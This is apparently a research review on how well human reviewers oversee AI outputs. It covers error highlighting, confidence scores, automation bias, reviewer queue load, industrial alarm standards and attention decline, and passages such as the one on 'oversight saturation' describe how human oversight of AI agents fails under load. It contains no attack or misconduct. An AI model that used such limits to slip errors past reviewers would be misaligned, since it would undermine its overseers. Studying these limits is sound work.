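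Highlights helped most clearly with serious errors. The researchers had planted 13 of these, such as reversed numbers and added negations, and translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of them than translators without. Overall quality scores barely improved, and most of the translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Reviewers' opinions are therefore a poor guide to how many highlights they can use.

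### Sparse and dense highlighting

Suppose a page contains 40 claims, of which 3 are wrong. A sparse rule highlights 5 claims, including 2 of the errors. A dense rule highlights 20 claims, including all 3 errors. A detector with a d′ of about 1.8 could produce roughly either result, depending on its threshold. For the table, suppose also that the reviewer checks all the highlighted claims and no others, and recognises every error among them.

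| | Claims checked | Errors found | Claims checked per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse rule | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Dense rule | 20 | 3 | 6.7 |
| Check everything | 40 | 3 | 13.3 |

The averages understate the work needed to find the last error. Moving from the sparse rule to the dense one adds 15 checks and finds one more error. If a check takes two minutes, that is half an hour's work, which is worth it only if missing the error would do enough harm.

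The better rule also depends on how much time the reviewer has. With time for 10 checks, a reviewer using the sparse rule could check all 5 highlighted claims and 5 of the other 35 at random, finding 2.1 errors on average. Under the dense rule, they would have to choose 10 of 20 identical highlights and would find 1.5 on average. The dense rule finds more errors starting at 16 checks, and with 20 checks it finds 3 instead of 2.4. Highlighting more claims than a reviewer has time to check can therefore mean they find fewer errors, unless a darker shade shows which claims to check first.

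Pages with few errors are also hard for detectors. *SOPO* (2026), a method for training models to mark false passages, reports that the most persistently difficult texts were often those with exactly one false passage, because the model kept marking correct passages too. Highlights may also start or end in the wrong place. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a test of such detectors, a language model's highlights at least partly covered 74.9% of 10,066 false passages. But highlights that were too long exceeded the error by 23 words on average, and those that were too short fell 31 words short. A reviewer who checks only the highlighted words could miss part of the error.

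The reliability of the highlights affects how people use them. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, had online workers classify research abstracts and product reviews with the supposedly relevant passages highlighted. They varied the share of texts with useful highlights from none to all. Useful highlights saved time on two of the three tasks but did not significantly improve accuracy, while poor ones could reduce it. When 83% of the highlights were useful and each screen showed six long abstracts, the typical time per abstract fell from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds. Workers tended to be slowest when only a third of the texts had useful highlights. They were faster when none did, possibly because they had learned to ignore the highlights.

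### Has anyone varied the number of highlights?

The closest evidence comes from mammography, where software marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays for radiologists. In *Interpretation time for screening mammography*, Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues (2020) examined 1,832 routine readings by ten radiologists. The number of marks ranged from 0 to 17, with a median of 2. The researchers expected radiologists to disregard the marks when there were many, but found no sign of this. Reading time was 4.35% longer with each additional mark. At that rate, a mammogram that takes 120 seconds without marks would take 125 seconds with one mark and 184 with ten. However, few mammograms had that many marks. Mammograms with more marks may also be harder to read anyway, although the analysis adjusted for breast density and the radiologist's findings.

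Extra time can be worthwhile even when most marks are false. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms that had originally passed as clear, including 31 from women later found to have cancer. The software placed 2.8 marks per case, and only about one mark in twenty was on a cancer. With the marks, radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2%, but they also recalled healthy women in 23.9% of readings, up from 16.9%. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* (2009) describes a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks yet found 19.5% more cancers.

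One experiment, *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (Zheng et al., 2001), varied the number of false marks directly. Seven radiologists read 209 images with no marks and with four sets of marks, which covered either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and averaged either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. The set with 90% coverage and 0.5 false marks per image improved detection. Performance fell as the marks became less accurate, and radiologists also missed more abnormalities in the unmarked areas. However, adding false marks both increases the number of marks the radiologist has to look at and lowers the chance that each one is real.

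*Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024) showed 104 employees of a technology company the same AI-written answer, with either all of it coloured by factuality score or only the low-scoring parts coloured. It also compared colouring by word with colouring by phrase. Participants liked colour-coded phrases best. But they reported only their trust, their preferences and how easy checking seemed, so the study does not show which version would help people find more errors.

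None of these experiments varied the number of highlights while keeping their accuracy the same and counting the errors people found, so there is no experimental basis for a fixed maximum, such as five or ten highlights per page. A proper test would need pages with different numbers of errors, because once every error on a page is highlighted, any additional highlights would be false.

### Where working memory matters

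A reviewer can use more highlights than working memory can hold, because highlights stay on the page. The reviewer can check one, forget it and go on to the next, just as a proofreader can work through 30 marked misprints. Working memory holds the information a person is keeping in mind and using at a given moment. Psychologists often put its capacity at about four items when people can't rehearse or group them, but that is a limit on what people can hold in mind without looking. The people correcting street scenes had about six coloured boxes in front of them and reported no more mental effort than those with plain boxes.

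The limit on working memory matters when a signal disappears, as a spoken warning or a brief pop-up does, and when flagged passages depend on one another. Suppose a financial report has a doubtful exchange rate on page 2 and doubtful totals on pages 5, 9 and 12. To judge the totals, the reviewer has to remember the rate and which figures used it, because separate highlights do not show the connection. A reviewer who must approve or reject a whole treatment plan with seven doubtful points faces a similar problem, because they have to weigh the points together. Even a single check can strain memory if the reviewer has to keep several details of a claim in mind while reading a long source document.

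Software can reduce some of what the reviewer has to remember by showing linked passages side by side or placing the source next to the claim. It can also track what the reviewer has already checked. In the translation study, a highlight disappeared as soon as the translator edited the word. The software also had a button for clearing a segment's highlights, so that translators could dismiss those they had checked and decided to leave alone.

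## Do displayed confidence scores improve human judgement?

Developers display confidence scores hoping that people will follow the AI when its score is high and use their own judgement when it is low. Each would then make up for the other's weaknesses, so the two together would be more accurate than either alone. Researchers call this result complementarity.

For displayed confidence scores to improve human judgement, they have to separate right outputs from wrong ones, and the person has to read them correctly. The person also has to do better than the AI on the low-scoring cases, which usually means knowing something the AI doesn't. Suppose an AI judges 100 cases. It is right on 57 of the 60 cases it gives high scores and 24 of the 40 it gives low scores, for a total of 81. A person who accepts the high-scoring answers and judges the other 40 cases alone will bring the total to 87 if they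 get 75% of those cases right. If they get only 55% right, the total falls to 79, which is worse than accepting all the AI's answers. The change in accuracy equals the share of cases with low scores multiplied by the difference between the person's accuracy and the AI's on those cases.

It is harder than it may seem to gain from confidence scores when there are only two possible answers. A calibrated score can't fall below 50%, because the AI could then give the other answer. Although 60% looks low, the AI is right in 60% of the cases where it gives that score. The person has to do better than that, and those cases may be hard for everyone.

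### Changing trust without improving accuracy

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had 72 people each make 40 predictions about other people's incomes with an AI's help. Showing the AI's confidence scores changed how far people trusted it, mostly when the scores were above 80%, but did not make the joint decisions more accurate. Cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, so a low score led them to rely on their own judgement where it was weakest.

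In a later experiment with the same kind of task, Li, Yang and colleagues (*As Confidence Aligns*, 2025) asked people to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants were right 63.9% of the time without help, while the AI was right in 80% of the cases it advised on. The AI's confidence scores were close to calibrated, so even a prediction scored at 65% was about as likely to be right as the average participant's unaided judgement. The loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment were in a similar position, since they had no useful information that the AI lacked.

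Clinicians also respond to scores, and more to low ones than to high ones. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) had 28 professionals in breast cancer care classify ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. An AI that was 81% accurate suggested a diagnosis, at first without scores and in later rounds with a probability for each of the three diagnoses. When the top probability was below 90%, the clinicians trusted the suggestion less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no probabilities. Top probabilities of 90% or more had no significant effect on trust, agreement or time taken.

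Rezaeian and colleagues also report that high scores made diagnoses less accurate, which they attribute to over-reliance, but the evidence for this is doubtful. They report a significant drop of 1.5 percentage points for high scores (p = 0.020) and a non-significant drop of 8.7 points for low scores (p = 0.675). Both results can be right only if the first estimate is about 30 times as precise as the second, but the estimates for high and low scores are about equally precise for trust, agreement and time. A misplaced entry in the table seems more likely. The AI's confidence also varied with the image, so low-scoring images may have been harder to diagnose.

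### Good labels, bad labels and corrected scores

People are likely to follow confidence scores even when the scores are misleading. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People answered alone first, which may limit over-reliance, and then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, while people in a pilot test had been right on about 26%, so participants had much to gain from its advice.

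The researchers chose the confidence labels in advance. Eight puzzles had matching labels, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. Seven had reversed labels, and the other five were labelled medium. After people saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with matching labels and by 2 points on those with reversed labels. Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels calibrated, but they varied something closer to discrimination.

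They also measured two kinds of error. Automation bias here means giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and conservatism bias means rejecting the AI's right answer and keeping a wrong one. They express each as an odds ratio, where a value above 1 means people made the error more often than they avoided it.

| AI's stated confidence | Automation bias (AI wrong) | Conservatism bias (AI right) |
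|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

People who started with the right answer usually kept it, but they switched to a wrong answer more often when it was labelled high confidence than when it was labelled low. The label had a much larger effect when the advice was correct. People mostly accepted correct advice when the label was high and rejected it when the label was low, so mistaken low labels led them to discard good advice.

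These results don't show that labels are better than no labels, because nobody saw the AI's answers without them. Some of the 20-point gain would have come from the advice alone, and the matching and reversed labels were on different puzzles. People were also poor judges of the advice's quality. They rated it more useful when the label was high than when it was low (2.48 versus 1.87 on a four-point scale), but only slightly more useful when the label was matching than when it was reversed (2.21 versus 2.09).

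Ordinary calibration changes much less than this, because it generally leaves the cases in the same order. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested its effect on 150 people who saw rain forecasts and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor event, and on 175 who decided whether to approve loans. Calibration cut the error in the rain model's scores from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8, and in the loan model's from 6.4 to 0.6. But people's decisions followed the calibrated scores about as closely as they followed the original ones, and their stated trust did not change.

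Nizri and colleagues then adjusted the scores for the way people respond to probabilities. According to prospect theory, an account of choice under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The theory describes the weight of a probability p as

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ sets the strength of the distortion. At the value the researchers used, 0.71, people treat a 90% chance as if it were about 79%, and a 10% chance as if it were about 17%. To get the response that a 79% chance deserves, a system would therefore show about 90%. When the researchers added this correction to the calibrated scores, people's decisions followed the model significantly more closely in both tasks.

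However, the experiment measured agreement with the model, not whether people made better decisions. Closer agreement helps only when the model is the better judge. The corrected number is also no longer the true probability, so it would mislead a reviewer who compared it with a threshold based on the harm from each kind of mistake. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which exaggerated confidence improved people's accuracy, but warn that exaggeration could be harmful when the AI is wrong and the stakes are high.

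### Self-confidence that drifts towards the AI's

People decide whether to follow a score by comparing it with their own confidence. This works only if their confidence helps predict whether they are right, and seeing an AI's scores may make it a worse guide. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 270 participants judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone, stating their confidence each time. Their average confidence moved towards the AI's average of 80% while they worked with it, and was still closer to 80% than at the start when they worked alone again. The effect did not differ significantly between participants who took advice from the AI, those who shared the decision with it and those who only watched it decide.

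At the start, more confident participants tended to be slightly more accurate, but this weak correlation fell from 0.17 to 0.06 in the second stage and 0.03 in the third. Most participants were overconfident, though less confident than the AI. As their confidence rose towards the AI's, they became more overconfident because their accuracy had not improved. Among those who took advice from the AI, participants with the worst-calibrated confidence rejected right advice more often, followed wrong advice less often and made less accurate decisions overall.

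No group judged all 120 cases without the AI, so practice may explain part of the change. But accuracy stayed level, and some participants who had been more confident than the AI became less confident, which practice would not easily explain.

The drift was weaker when participants learned after each case whether they had been right. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) also reports that feedback, or a prompt to reflect, brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, although the prompt made the task more demanding. A reviewer of AI outputs may rarely get such feedback, because the errors they miss may never be discovered.

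### Following wrong advice

Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the aid did not point it out (an error of omission). *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that aviation researchers first described the bias and that medical researchers later found it among users of clinical decision support.

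In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured errors of commission by giving 27 radiologists some deliberately wrong suggestions. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

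| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences overstate the harm from wrong advice if correct advice also helped. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers acknowledged they had not compared the results with readings done without AI, so it is unclear how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own.

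People also followed wrong advice in other experiments, though the rate varied. Radiologists in a Milan study followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) notes that in chest radiography, clinicians followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

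Experience protected readers from AI errors more in a test with brain scans than in the mammography experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked a harmless blood vessel as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery wall. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers, but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each group contributed only 30 such readings, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. One possible reason for the difference between the experiments is that an expert can recognise a marked vessel as harmless, while a BI-RADS rating leaves more room for judgement.

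### Missing what the aid missed

In errors of omission, people have no advice to examine. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme examined 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with commercial software that marked suspicious areas. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The set included 14 cancers that the software had failed to mark. The typical reader found 71% of these without the software and 39% with it. Readers also fixed their gaze on fewer points per second when they looked at the cancers the software had missed.

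Every reader did the unaided round first, so the experiment can't completely separate the software's effect from that of a second reading. The set also contained far more missed cancers than a reader would see in ordinary screening. But other evidence supports the same conclusion, including the 2001 experiment in which Zheng and colleagues varied the accuracy of the marks. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a paper on people's tendency to miss rare targets, also describes search experiments in which inaccurate computer marks led to more missed cancers.

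Looking less at unmarked areas can be reasonable. Gommers and colleagues had 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. RSNA, a North American radiology society, reported that the radiologists were more accurate with AI support and spent more time examining areas that contained lesions. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* notes that they also looked at less of the breast overall. Looking at less saves effort when the software has marked the right place, but it makes a cancer harder to find if the software has missed it.

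Whether readers gain overall depends on how often the software misses cancers. In Taib and colleagues' set, the software had marked 26 cancers and missed 14. If readers find 32 percentage points fewer of the unmarked cancers, they have to find about 17 points more of the marked ones to detect as many cancers as they would without the software. If the software marked 90% of cancers, a gain of about 3.6 points would be enough. This calculation is rough because it treats the typical reader's results as an average.

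### Errors the AI makes with high confidence

A high score can reduce scrutiny, much as a missing mark can. In the example of 100 cases, 3 of the 60 high-scoring answers were wrong. A person who accepts all 60 will miss those errors, including any they would have caught alone. The score can't help them find these errors because the system gave the wrong answers high scores too. Low-scoring errors are less dangerous because a low score at least gives the person a reason to check.

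This limits one proposed remedy for automation bias. Dratsch suggested, in an RSNA article about the mammography experiment, that showing the probability of each output could help users to question it. That should work when a wrong suggestion has a low probability, but showing a probability of 95% makes a wrong suggestion more persuasive. Fregosi and colleagues' results are consistent with this, and Jain and colleagues found that showing an AI's verdict with its confidence caused over-reliance.

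A score attached to a mark can also make people less concerned about it. Taib and colleagues' set contained 14 mammograms of healthy breasts on which the software had raised false alarms. Readers cleared 39% of these with the software, compared with 21% without it. In one example, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area when they worked alone. Only two did with the software, which showed marks scored at 35%, 35% and 10%. The modest scores may have led the others to conclude that nothing was wrong. They were right about this woman, but readers could miss a cancer with the same scores for the same reason.

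A lower threshold for marking would leave fewer cancers unmarked, but the extra marks take time to check. Typical reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms without marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

### Rejecting good advice

People can also give an AI too little weight, which researchers often call algorithm aversion. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a joint statement by radiology societies, describes it as the counterpart of automation bias. The same group of people can show both tendencies. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The table shows what happened when the AI disagreed with a right answer or could have corrected a wrong one.

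| | Answers at stake | Ended up wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, person right at first | 203 | 94 |
| AI right, person wrong at first | 481 | 281 |

People made errors of commission, shown in the first row, nearly half the time. But they lost about three times as many right answers by not using good advice. The published counts imply that accuracy rose only from 65% to 68%, whereas accepting every suggestion would have raised it to 78%.

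In the same experiment, 18 people saw the AI's confidence beside their own, and their accuracy improved significantly (p = 0.004). This is one of the more favourable results for displayed confidence, but the group was small. The display also made people consider their own confidence, which may have helped by itself.

Experts can also underweight AI advice, as the loan specialists did when they overruled a more accurate AI. In other settings, some scepticism is useful. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) studied screening in which a second reader reviews the first reader's opinion. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from an AI rather than a person. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly identified. Final accuracy was still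 lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% compared with 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

People's confidence in their own answer can affect whether they wrongly accept or wrongly reject an AI's answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people solve visual puzzles before and after seeing an AI's answer. The odds that a person would adopt a conflicting answer were about 42% lower for each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale. An unsure novice is therefore at risk of following a wrong answer that the AI gives with high confidence, while a confident expert is more likely to discard a right answer that it gives with low confidence.

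Raising the displayed scores would lead the expert to accept more right answers, but it would also lead the novice to accept more wrong ones. Lowering them would have the opposite effect. To reduce both wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances, developers need scores that better separate right answers from wrong ones, or reviewers need a way to check the answer itself.

### Prediction sets and verbal hedges

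A prediction set replaces a single answer and its score with a list of plausible answers. To build one, a developer takes questions with known answers and looks at the probability the model gave each right answer. Suppose this probability was at least 15% on nine questions out of ten. For each new question, the system then lists every answer with a probability of at least 15%. If the new questions resemble the old ones, about 90% of the lists will contain the right answer.

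A longer list means the model is more uncertain. The person sees one answer if the probabilities for four answers are 92%, 5%, 2% and 1%, but three if they are 45%, 30%, 20% and 5%. Such a list may suit a reviewer who can't produce the answer unaided but can choose among a few candidates, such as a doctor who can order a test to tell two diseases apart. It helps someone with no further information less, because they still have to guess.

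Prediction sets don't remove confident errors either. The 90% is an average over all questions, so the lists may include the right answer more often on easy questions and less often on hard ones. When a list has only one answer, the reader can't tell from the list whether that answer is right. Such a list may discourage checking even more than a score does, because it shows no alternatives.

Cohen and colleagues tested a similar display that gave the AI's probability for every possible answer. They selected puzzles so that the AI was right on 60% of them, and 20 people worked with each kind of help. On the visual puzzles, people who saw the probabilities were right 60.5% of the time, the highest figure for any kind of help but not significantly better than seeing the AI's answer alone. On questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, people were right 47.0% of the time with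 the probabilities and 48.5% with only the AI's answer. With the probabilities, they agreed with just 55% of the AI's right answers, so giving the AI's answers too little weight was a large part of the problem.

The probabilities did contain useful information. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the visual puzzles would have been 69.5% if the AI's answer had been used whenever its top probability was far enough ahead of the next, and the person's answer otherwise. They calculated this afterwards from the same people's answers, so it is not a test of the rule in use, but it is another case in which software could have used a score better than people did.

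Written explanations helped people much more than probabilities did on the law questions. People who saw a language model's explanation were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 60% for the AI alone. They could check the steps in an explanation, whereas a probability only indicated how sure to be. The explanations didn't help in this way on the visual puzzles, and even on the law questions people left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

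A verbal hedge, such as "I'm not certain, but", puts the uncertainty into the answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people tend to overestimate how accurate language models' answers are, especially when the explanations are long. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, people estimated accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those estimates are beliefs, so better estimates may not lead to better decisions. A hedge also depends on the same internal confidence as a score, so it will be missing when the model is confidently wrong.

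## How many flags can one reviewer check in an hour?

Every flag takes time to check, whether or not it points to a real error. If most flags are false, reviewers may start to ignore them. Even a reviewer who takes every flag seriously will fall behind if flags arrive faster than the reviewer can check them.

### When a queue starts to grow

A reviewer's load is the rate at which flags arrive multiplied by the average time it takes to check one. If 12 flags arrive each hour and each takes four minutes, the reviewer has 48 minutes of work an hour, so the load is 0.8. At 20 flags an hour, the load is 1.33. The reviewer can check only 15 an hour, so the backlog grows by five an hour and reaches 40 by the end of an eight-hour day. Clearing it would take another two hours and 40 minutes. The backlog will keep growing until fewer flags arrive, someone else helps or the reviewer spends less time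 on each one.

Delays build up well before the load reaches 1, because flags don't arrive at even intervals. At 12 an hour, three might still arrive in the same minute after a quiet 15 minutes. The third then waits about eight minutes before the reviewer opens it, and the reviewer can't use the idle time before the burst to shorten that wait.

In the simplest model of a queue, one reviewer takes flags in order, the flags arrive at random, and checking times vary widely around an average. The average time from a flag's arrival to the end of its check is then

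W = s / (1 − load)

where s is the average checking time. To see why, suppose a new flag finds L others ahead of it on average. In this model, a check already under way has as long left, on average, as a new one. The new flag therefore waits for L checks and then for its own, so W = s(L + 1). The average number of flags in the system also equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one stays. Replacing L with that product gives W = s + load × W, which rearranges to the formula.

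| Flags per hour (four minutes each) | Load | Average number waiting or being checked | Average time until checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 8 minutes |
| 12 | 0.80 | 4 | 20 minutes |
| 13.5 | 0.90 | 9 | 40 minutes |
| 14.25 | 0.95 | 19 | 80 minutes |

Going from 12 flags an hour to 13.5 adds six minutes of work but doubles the delay. These are long-run averages, so a shift that starts with an empty queue may end before delays get that long. Delays are shorter when flags arrive evenly spaced and longer when they arrive in bursts.

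A delay matters only if something is waiting for the answer. Someone checking yesterday's land records can work at a load close to 1, because it hardly matters whether a page waits ten minutes or two hours. But if an AI agent has to stop until a person approves its next step, a load of 0.9 may already be too high.

### What the alarm standards recommend

Operators in refineries and chemical plants have long had a similar problem with alarms. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published recommended limits in 1999 in its guide EEMUA 191. Two later standards, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, use largely the same figures.

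Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, list EEMUA's categories for a plant that is running steadily. An average of fewer than six alarms an hour is very likely to be acceptable, and six to 12 is manageable. More than 30 is likely to be over-demanding, and more than 60 is very likely to be unacceptable. VanCamp, in *Alarm Management By the Numbers*, gives 12 an hour as the most that an operator can manage over the long term. An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes, and under EEMUA's definition it ends when fewer than five arrive in ten minutes. Staff at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the 1994 explosion there, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page by HSE, the British safety regulator.

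The lower figures are based on the time an operator needs to deal with each alarm. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gives about ten minutes as the expected time for an operator to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the process recover before dealing with the next one. Hollifield writes in *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* that operators can generally handle one alarm every ten minutes without neglecting their other duties.

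VanCamp, a member of the ISA-18.2 committee, writes that these suggested limits rest largely on the practical experience of companies on the various committees, and that more research into human performance is needed. Reising and Montgomery report that people in industry have also criticized the limits for not accounting for a plant's size, complexity or level of automation.

Reising and Montgomery also collected records from 37 operator consoles, which averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes. About a third of the consoles met the target of less than one alarm per ten minutes, and roughly another quarter had between one and two. But 24 of the 37 had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms. Plants can therefore meet the target for steady running, although the data were more likely to come from better-performing consoles. The records don't show whether operators make more mistakes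 when alarm rates are above the target.

The figure of ten alarms in ten minutes has more direct support. Reising and Montgomery describe an earlier study in which researchers analysed videos of operators responding to simulated emergencies and estimated that each alarm took about 49 seconds. Other research suggested that work should fill no more than 80% of the time available. Dividing 49 seconds by 0.8 gives about one minute per alarm, or ten in ten minutes.

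### Testing operators at higher rates

The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of plant operators and automation companies, paid for two experiments to test the targets. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes both. In the first, students handled alarms on a pipeline simulator in ten-minute sessions. They responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms per session, but significantly more slowly at 20. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2015) therefore recommends no more than one alarm a minute. The experiment tested no rate between 10 and 20 alarms per session, so performance could have started to worsen anywhere in that range.

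In the second experiment, *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, Buddaraju (2011) had 25 working pipeline and refinery operators handle 15, 20, 25 or 30 alarms per ten minutes in hour-long sessions. As the standards recommend, 80% of the alarms were low priority. The operators took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, when a queue began to form. Operators responded to high- and medium-priority alarms about equally fast by spending less time on low-priority ones.

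The load formula predicts this queue. Thirty alarms at 26 seconds each come to 780 seconds of work in a 600-second period, a load of 1.3. At that load, about 42 of the 180 alarms would still be waiting after an hour. At the lowest rate, 15 alarms at 19 seconds each take 285 seconds, a load of 0.48. The calculation assumes that operators worked on each alarm for the whole measured time. If the clock started when the alarm appeared, the 26 seconds include some waiting and the true load was lower.

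The operators seem to have kept up with 25 alarms per ten minutes, or 150 an hour, which is more than 12 times the manageable rate given in the standards. Much of the gap arises because the operators had nothing else to do during the experiment. In a real control room, they also monitor and adjust the process, keep records and talk to colleagues. The recommended maximum of 12 alarms an hour takes about five minutes at 26 seconds each, or ten minutes at 49 seconds each, which leaves most of the hour for other work.

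The recommended rates also allow time to see whether the response worked, and they are meant to apply day after day, not for a single hour. A long-term average has to be low partly because it can hide floods. In Hollifield's example, a week averaged 0.96 alarms per ten minutes, well within the target, but included one flood of 118 alarms in 40 minutes and another of 134 in 30 minutes. If operators can handle ten alarms every ten minutes, they would have missed 182 during those floods.

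Chemical Processing calls the standards conservative, and the experiment supports this for short periods of simple alarms. The experiment can't show how many alarms an operator could handle while doing other duties through a 12-hour shift.

### Checking AI outputs takes longer

People who check an AI's claims often have to look for evidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that people asked to research whether AI-written sentences were accurate averaged 25.2 judgements an hour, or about two minutes and 23 seconds each. At that rate, the 116 flags in the running example would take 4.6 hours, compared with 50 minutes at 26 seconds each.

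If the 116 flags arrive over an eight-hour day, the reviewer receives 14.5 an hour, a load of 0.58. The simple queueing formula then gives an average of 5.6 minutes from a flag's arrival to the end of its check.

This estimate may be too optimistic, because the 25.2 judgements an hour included many sentences on which the AI was confident, and flagged outputs are likely to be harder. In later experiments that used only sentences with an AI confidence of 0.75 or less, people averaged 14.2 judgements an hour. At that rate, the 116 flags would take 8.2 hours, a load of 1.02, so the reviewer could not finish them in the day even without a break. Difficulty may not explain the whole difference, because people may also have been checking more carefully. In a further round, people who had become more accurate with practice averaged only 13.0 judgements an hour.

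An overloaded reviewer can keep up by checking less carefully, so there may be no visible backlog. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who used AI agents said that when time was short, they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents work faster than people can review them, and warns that this point can be reached unnoticed, long before anything fails.

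*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more of an agent's actions to a person can make the system less safe. Suppose a reviewer recognises 90% of the errors they check for four minutes each, but only 70% of those they check for two. The detector in the running example raises 116 flags, 18 of them real errors. A reviewer who spends four minutes on each flag finds about 16 errors in 7.7 hours. With a looser threshold, the same detector would raise about 232 flags, 19 of them real errors. To check them all in the same time, the reviewer could spend only two minutes on each and would find about 13 errors. The extra flags would help only if the reviewer also had more time to check them.

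### How attention declines during a long session

Checking may also become less reliable as a session goes on. Psychologists have studied this since the 1940s with vigilance tasks, in which a person watches for occasional signals over a long period. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of this research by Klein and Feltmate (2025), describes Norman Mackworth's 1948 finding that people detected fewer signals after the first half-hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. The decline typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it comes in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*.

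A 1995 analysis of 42 studies, which Klein and Feltmate summarise, found that sensitivity fell between the first and last parts of a session, with an average effect size of 0.71 (the fall divided by a measure of the random variation in people's scores). An earlier review found that d′, a measure of sensitivity, fell by about 20% where it fell significantly. A fall of that size would take a reviewer from a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% to about 85% and 15%, if the reviewer remained equally willing to report an error.

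Researchers still disagree about how much of the decline is a loss of sensitivity. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes evidence that people often become more cautious about reporting a signal, rather than less able to detect it. A more cautious reviewer would miss more errors but also change fewer correct outputs, and a clearer rule about when to report a doubt might help. If sensitivity falls, the same rule would only reduce misses by adding false alarms. Klein and Feltmate add that people may stop looking for a while, which could be mistaken for a mixture of lower sensitivity and greater caution. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but say its cause is still a central open question.

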